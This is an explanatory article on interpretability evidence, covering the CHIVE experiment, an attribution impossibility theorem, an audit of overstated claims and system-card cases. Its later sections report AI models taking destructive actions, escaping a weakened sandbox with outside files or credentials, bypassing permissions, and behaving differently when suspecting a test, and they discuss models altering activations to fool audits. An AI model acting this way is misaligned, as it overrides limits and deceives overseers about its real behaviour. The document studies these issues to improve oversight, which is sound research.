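One investigation began with a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A user's script contained the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first value, rounds down and adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake because they suggest the limits of a range. It tested this idea and several others.

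| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error, out of 30 | Change in percentage points | How CHIVE classes the claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | | |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 1 | 83 | True |
| Rename only max, to a | 5 | 70 | True |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 13 | 43 | Neither |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 17 | 30 | Neither |
| Add a comment saying what each value does | 22 | 13 | False |
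| Remove the rest of the script | 28 | 7 | False |

CHIVE counts a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. It leaves out claims in between, because two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt can easily differ by 10 points through chance. The false claims are hard to dismiss, since each is a hypothesis that the agent chose to test.

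The program took up to two true and two false claims from each investigation. The researchers then used language models to remove claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the effect did not reappear when an agent repeated the edit. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma, of which 682 were true.

In the main experiment, the reader was another language model, Claude Opus 4.8. It received the conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the comparison conditions, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations.

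### Three tools that read activations

Activation oracles, which AuditBench also tested, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write the question in ordinary words and put placeholder tokens in front of it. At each placeholder, they add an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h:

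h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The scaling gives both vectors the same length. The oracle learns from about a million examples, including questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after the place the activations came from. In the CHIVE experiment, the predictor chose a passage of the conversation and sent the oracle a question about it.

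*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains why these answers are hard to judge. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text alone. Such an answer adds nothing for a predictor that already has the whole conversation.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description of an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, V, turns an activation h into a paragraph of text, and the other, R, tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone. Training makes

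‖h − R(V(h))‖²

small on average. The descriptions in their paper preserved enough information to explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found made-up details in NLA descriptions. For example, the description of a text about a dynasty might name a king who doesn't appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

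The researchers also have some evidence that the descriptions capture information the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse instead of a rabbit. They then turned both versions back into activations and steered the model along the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

The third tool was an SAE. The predictor chose up to 32 tokens for each call to the SAE or the NLA. The NLA returned a description for each token, and the SAE returned the labels of its 15 most active features.

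### No gain over reading the conversation

The table shows the results for Gemma with three predictors. The score is AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
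| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and SAE clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either.

The researchers tried hard to find a setting in which the tools would help. They allowed between 2 and 10 calls per claim and between 16 and 64 tokens per call, and had another model spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. For short conversations, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token at once. They also repeated the test on all 4,433 claims about Gemma, without the filters, and on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning switched on. None of this produced uplift. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three of them on NLAs, so unfamiliarity with the tools is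 unlikely to explain the result.

The tools would also have failed to help if the conversation already contained all the information useful for predicting the outcome. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some effects may be unpredictable until someone tries the edit, but there seems to have been some room to improve. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. On unfiltered claims from new investigations, these models scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus did from the conversation alone. They probably learned general patterns in the model's behaviour rather than how to inspect their own activations, because a different model trained on the same data predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well in a separate test.

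### Causes and behaviours without the link between them

Each tool reversed between 8% and 16% of Opus's answers, mostly to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. That prediction was correct for false claims and wrong for true ones. With the NLA, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, leaving overall accuracy about two points lower than without the tool.

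Each claim is that something in the prompt drives a behaviour. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. In a sample of 479 true claims, a judge model found an explicit causal statement in the NLA's descriptions for only three, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions of every token, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

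Weaker hints were more common. The judge found at least one for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the hints carried some information about whether a claim was true. Combining them with the predictions made from the conversation alone raised the AUROC by only 0.001, which suggests that the predictor could already get most of this information from the conversation.

All three tools describe activations from a conversation that has already happened. In Pearl's terms, they provide evidence of association, but the claims are about the result of an intervention.

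A reading can still help a predictor infer the cause. For the randomNum error, the NLA described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed the predictor to the misleading names. Three examples from earlier runs show that other readings helped or harmed predictions depending on what the predictor inferred from them.

In one case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The edit added a reminder that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained nothing about the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor concluded, correctly, that the reminder would have no effect.

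The same kind of inference failed for a headline about a television star who gave "the crew" more than expected. Gemma had responded with a story about the star's secret charity work. Changing "crew" to "fans" made the charity story disappear. The NLA's explanation at the word "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the word didn't matter.

The NLA could also suggest a convincing but wrong cause. Gemma had to choose a channel on the streaming site Twitch and picked "xqc", the name of a famous streamer. It copied the name from the default for an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned towards the correct answer.

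In the auditing games where these tools helped, a planted behaviour often appeared as a concept that was absent from the conversation. CHIVE's behaviours depend on something in the prompt, so the predictor is less likely to learn anything new from a list of active concepts.

### What the result doesn't cover

The tools could only read activations. The researchers ruled out steering and patching because these would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. They did not test circuits or attribution graphs, which might contain more information about causes. They suggest that activations alone may not contain enough information to establish what caused a behaviour, or that current tools may fail to extract it.

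The behaviours were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories, and the main results cover only those with a clear cause. The tools might be more useful for a complicated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, because the model may represent what it is doing more distinctly. But their failure on simple behaviours gives little reason to expect this.

Language models made the predictions, and they read long conversations well. People might miss more in the text than these models and so gain more from a tool, or they might be misled more easily. A related experiment suggests that the reader's ability matters. Researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models. The explanations helped the weakest of the five predict the effects of edits but made the strongest less accurate, because the explanations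 were specific, confident and often wrong.

Running the edited prompt answers CHIVE's questions directly, without an interpretability tool. The experiment matters as a stand-in for cases that are harder to check, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. For such cases, including those in Anthropic's reports on its own models, *Would this change your answer?* treats causal claims based on interpretability tools as only suggestive evidence.

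Tools might instead help researchers think of causes that nobody had considered. To test this, the researchers took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with NLAs. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the NLA descriptions led them to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not. Two older Claude models received a description of each behaviour and guessed its cause. For every behaviour, the cause found with the NLA was among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But there were only four cases, and the people who described the behaviours to the models already knew the causes, so their wording may have given hints. The test also provides little evidence about how useful the tools are for searching thousands of conversations for a problem that nobody has noticed.

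### A theorem about input attributions

Some explanation methods skip the network's internal activity and give each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. For example, they may say how much an applicant's credit score contributed to a loan decision. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether these numbers reveal what would happen if the input changed slightly. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

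- Complete: the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline.
- Linear: if the model just adds up separate functions of each part of the input, the contribution of each part depends only on its own function.

Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

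The theorem assumes that the part of the input in question can vary continuously and that some of the baseline lies outside the small range of changes the user cares about. It also assumes that the family of possible models includes models that behave in any given way within that range and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this last assumption.

Suppose a user wants to distinguish behaviour A from behaviour B near a certain input, for instance whether the output rises or falls. Let p_A be the lowest probability, over all models with behaviour A, that the user correctly identifies it from the contributions, and let p_B be the same for B. The theorem states that

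p_A + p_B ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the contributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

A loan model whose only input is a credit score shows why. It outputs 0.5 both for an applicant with a score of 600 and for the baseline applicant, whose score is 700. Completeness then requires the score's contribution to be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Between those two scores, the output could rise to 0.7 at 650 and fall back to 0.5, or it could fall to 0.3 at 650 and rise back to 0.5. A slightly higher score would help the applicant in the first case and hurt in the second, but the contribution is zero in both.

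The theorem concerns the worst case, which trained networks might avoid, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that measure only the effect of small changes to the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did noticeably better than guessing on images.

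They recommend changing the input and running the model many times, which is also how CHIVE measures the effects of its edits. This can take a lot of computation. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs, even if the model's output can't change abruptly.

Input attributions are not interpretability maps in the sense used here, because they don't link internal activity to concepts or steps. The proof depends on contributions that add up to a difference from a baseline, and the outputs of activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs don't add up this way. The proof therefore can't explain why those tools failed in the CHIVE experiment. It also doesn't apply to attribution graphs, despite the similar name, because those graphs concern features inside the network.

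## Claims in published papers and developers' reports

People who never see the data behind an interpretability finding depend on its wording. The sentence "The model encodes grammatical number in this layer" might summarise the accuracy of a probe, the effect of an ablation or a long series of experiments. The wording in a paper may claim more than the method can show. In a developer's report on a new model, the finding may also influence a judgement about whether the model is safe to release.

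### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues audited 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, selected to cover the main interpretability methods. They rated each of 186 claims twice on Pearl's three levels of causation, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording asserts.

| Level | Methods at this level | Wording at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probing, listing active SAE features | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
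| Intervention | Ablation, patching, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

A claim has a gap if its wording is at a higher level than the method behind it. For example, the claim that a model "encodes" a concept has a gap of two levels if it is based on a trained probe.

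Of the 185 claims with valid ratings, 99 (53.5%) had a gap (95% confidence interval: 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the gaps, because the rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%). The rate averaged 64% in papers on finding circuits and 35% in applied work.

These figures depend heavily on how a few words are interpreted. According to the appendix, 36 claims rested on observational methods, 150 on interventions and none on counterfactual methods. Any claim that used "encodes", "represents" or "the circuit" therefore automatically had a gap, so the audit comes close to counting how often researchers use such words. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from", and their own checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about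 association. On that reading, the probing paper in the example would have no gap.

Joshi and colleagues also deliberately ignored hedges in the audit, because they wanted to measure what a policymaker who skims the abstract might conclude. They rated "may encode" the same as "encodes", and they gave no credit to a paper with "the circuit" in its abstract and a later acknowledgment that other circuits might exist. When they reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47%.

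Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, extracted and rated the claims, while people set the definitions and reviewed the worked examples. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections to 16% of the claims, mostly about where in the paper they appeared. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated all the claims from the same written instructions. Their agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement, so the ratings of wording fell short. All seven models agreed on whether there was a gap for only 47.8% of the claims.

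Joshi and colleagues describe 47% to 54% as the robust range for the share of claims with gaps. But when Opus 4.5 repeated the ratings with a fixed prompt, it found gaps in only 41.9% of claims. "Roughly half" is therefore the most precise estimate these data support, and even that may be slightly high.

A gap doesn't mean a finding is wrong, and Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the field is untrustworthy. One audited paper claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, a stronger claim than its methods justified, but several groups have replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues also recorded whether each finding had been replicated. It would be more useful to know whether claims with gaps fail to replicate more often than others.

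Most gaps between claims and evidence would be easy to avoid with more precise wording. One paper states that a network "stores" facts in certain components, but elsewhere uses the more accurate "mediates factual predictions". Until such wording is standard, readers need to check which experiment a verb like "encodes" refers to.

### Three cases from system cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing tests of its abilities and risks. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic describes activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

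One use of these tools is to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. A model that recognises tests might behave better in them than in ordinary use. Sometimes it writes in the transcript that it suspects a test, but it may also recognise one without writing so.

Anthropic inhibited the representations of evaluation awareness inside Opus 4.6 and repeated its behavioural tests. According to the passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, the model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse. Other tests showed limited effects. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 may take part in harmful misuse more often in real use than the tests suggest.

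Another possible explanation, according to Anthropic, is that the model recognises misuse partly by assessing whether a request is a test, in which case it would also do this outside tests. thezvi comments that this should not be very hard to check. One could repeat the intervention on misuse attempts from ordinary use. If the representations respond only to tests, they should rarely be active on these requests, and inhibiting them should change little. If they help the model recognise misuse, inhibiting them should again make it more cooperative.

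The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Steering made the model write about being tested less often, but it seems to have had less effect on awareness the model did not express. If much of that awareness remained, the experiment may have underestimated how much awareness of being tested matters. Even so, this case has better support than most because Anthropic changed the activations and measured what the model did.

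In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Judging by its interpretability analyses, Anthropic adds, the model knows at the time that it is doing something "transgressive". The transcript shows the actions, but the claim about awareness comes from the analyses. The card's summary describes no intervention to test whether this awareness affected what the model did.

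Anthropic did one such analysis on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary of the methods, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, then used gradients to find the features that mattered causally. Their labels included "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

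A feature with the last of these labels might be active because the model represents its own action as wrong, or because the text describes wrongdoing, as a summary of a crime novel might. A gradient can show that a small change to the feature would affect the output, but not which explanation is right. Running the same model on a transcript of someone else's destructive action would help distinguish them. If the feature is just as active there, its activity is weak evidence that the model represents its own action as wrong.

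The newest case shows why developers want such evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment the model is supposed to stay inside. The models could solve most of the more than 1,800 tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

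Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also expressed, more often than any other recent Claude model, a suspicion that they were being evaluated. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore mean that the model respects limits better, recognises tests better, or both. The transcripts can't fully show which, because models don't always write down their suspicions. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

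Anthropic nevertheless judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low. Help Net Security lists four kinds of evidence that the company uses: interpretability research, external testing, checks during training and a review of internal transcripts. The list doesn't show whether the conclusion would change without the interpretability findings. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but complains that Anthropic's risk ratings ultimately come down to "vibes". A system card would be easier to assess if it stated beforehand which internal finding would lead to a higher rating.

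### What a reader of the transcript would have concluded

Four researchers, three of them at Anthropic, have raised similar concerns about the company's own system cards in *Would this change your answer?*, which describes the CHIVE experiment. They point out that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who has read only the transcript, so it is generally impossible to tell how much evidence came from the tool. They suggest that future investigations separate what the transcript shows from what only the tool revealed.

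Such a comparison can change how impressive a case looks. In one example, a model's reasoning reached the right answer to a problem, but the model kept stating a wrong one. Descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) suggested that the model had memorised the problem with the wrong answer during training. *Would this change your answer?* reports that, given only a description of the behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 named this cause first in all ten attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in six. The NLA was still useful if it helped to confirm the guess, but nobody needed it to think of the explanation.

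Auditors already suspect evaluation awareness when they begin, so a tool has to help them judge whether that suspicion is correct. CHIVE tested whether tools help with this, though on simpler behaviours, and found no benefit.

Statements about what a model believed are another problem. *Would this change your answer?* quotes one from a recent card: "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is worded as a description of the model's state, but it sounds reassuring because it implies a counterfactual, that the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had thought this was wrong.

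An experimenter could test the reassuring interpretation by adding a sentence to the prompt that forbids the bypass. If the model still bypassed the permissions just as often, that interpretation would be wrong. If it stopped, the result would fit the interpretation but not prove it, because the added sentence might have made the prompt look more like a test. The CHIVE researchers acknowledge that it is often hard to design an edit that isolates one cause.

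Researchers often take these readings after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception can differ greatly from an intention to deceive. A reading from just before the action would be better evidence of intent, although it could still reflect an option the model considered and then rejected.

The tools might still work better in system cards than in the CHIVE experiment, partly because the behaviours are more complicated and partly because, as the CHIVE researchers point out, investigators can focus on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising. But this selection can also mislead. Suppose a long transcript activates 2,000 features, and 1% of them have labels that are wrong but sound incriminating. An investigator who looks for the most striking labels will have 20 false ones to choose from. Checking a striking label on new transcripts would reduce this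 risk.

Most of the examples in the cards include caveats about how far to trust the tools. The CHIVE researchers still think the tools can be valuable, because the tools give evidence about internal states that no other method provides. But the researchers recommend treating causal claims based on a tool as suggestive until it has helped in an experiment whose answers someone can check. This advice seems right for the claim about Mythos 5's awareness. The Opus 4.6 claim has somewhat more support, because it also rests on an intervention.

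### The dispute over standards of evidence

Researchers disagree about what kind of evidence should count. Joshi and colleagues want every claim to specify the quantity measured, the interventions used and the alternative explanations that remain. For example, a study might report that patching certain attention heads changes the score of the correct name by a given amount on a given set of prompts, and add that patching other heads might have the same effect.

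Joshi and colleagues accept that practical success is enough when a method is used for exploration. For example, they mention that concepts extracted from a neural network have helped chess grandmasters improve, although nobody had proved that these were the only concepts that fitted. For safety, they argue, people also need to know when a method will stop working, and a stated assumption gives them something to check before they rely on the method.

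The proposed standard depends on the task. A map used to sort activations into two classes, such as harmful and harmless, only has to preserve the boundary between them. Steering requires the right subspace, and editing a single fact requires the right individual units within it. A map can therefore be good enough for a monitor that flags harmful requests but not for explaining how the model recognises them.

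Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a more pragmatic standard. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose a proxy task where success would mean progress towards their ultimate goal, and judge a method by its results on that task. Scores such as reconstruction error would then matter little, which makes sense because partly random SAEs do well on some of them. By this standard, the lack of uplift in CHIVE counts directly against the three tools it tested.

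Joshi and colleagues reply that a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They give the example of probes built on SAE features, which can fail on data unlike their training data. A pragmatist could answer that a proxy with more varied data would have revealed this without any theory of identifiability. When such a test is possible, the two approaches lead to much the same experiment. They differ more when it isn't, for example when researchers want to predict how a model will behave in a situation that has never occurred. Researchers then need a reason to expect that a good score on the proxy will carry over to the new situation.

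In November 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed a series of questions that lead from an observation to a mechanism. Researchers ask whether a neuron, a feature or a whole population of units is the right thing to study, whether the network uses the information they found, what job each component does, how these jobs depend on one another, and what stays the same when conditions change. At every stage, they also ask how much the answer depends on the measurement method.

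An experiment on mice shows why claims about how components are organised need their own evidence. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of a region in the front of its brain are active in a way that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Each side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown where the recovery came from.

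The research in the Mythos 5 card would have to go much further to answer these questions. A feature for wrongdoing suggests that the network represents something about its action. Researchers would need an intervention to show that the network uses this information, and more experiments to establish whether the information encourages the action, restrains it or merely describes it.

Hu and colleagues don't say how much evidence is enough for any of these questions, so their framework is less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But they don't intend it as a checklist, and they accept that a single study may address only some of the questions. Developers could still follow this approach by stating in a system card which of the questions their evidence answers.

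Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more ambitious case in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Because training can teach a model to appear well behaved, he wants interpretability to serve as an independent check that training has not influenced, like the test data that researchers keep separate from training data. Recent Claude models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which weakens the evidence from behaviour alone and makes such a check more attractive.

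In his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argues that current interpretability methods are too incomplete to show that a model is not deceptive, and that they should be one safeguard among several.

An unreliable check can still be useful if it catches problems that other checks miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an interpretability audit misses 50%. If their failures are independent, only 10% of dangerous models will pass both. If the audit catches only models that the behavioural tests also catch, 20% will still pass both.

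The failures may not be independent. In the CHIVE experiment, most of the useful hints in the NLA's descriptions were already available from the conversation. Developers could also make the check less independent by training models to produce reassuring readings, because a model might then learn to change its activations without changing its behaviour.

Researchers could measure how much an interpretability audit adds to behavioural tests, at least for planted behaviours. They would plant dangerous behaviours in many models, select the models that pass the behavioural tests, and mix them with sound ones. An interpretability team would then examine all the models without knowing which are which. Researchers would judge the audit by the share of dangerous models the team identifies and the share of sound models it wrongly flags.
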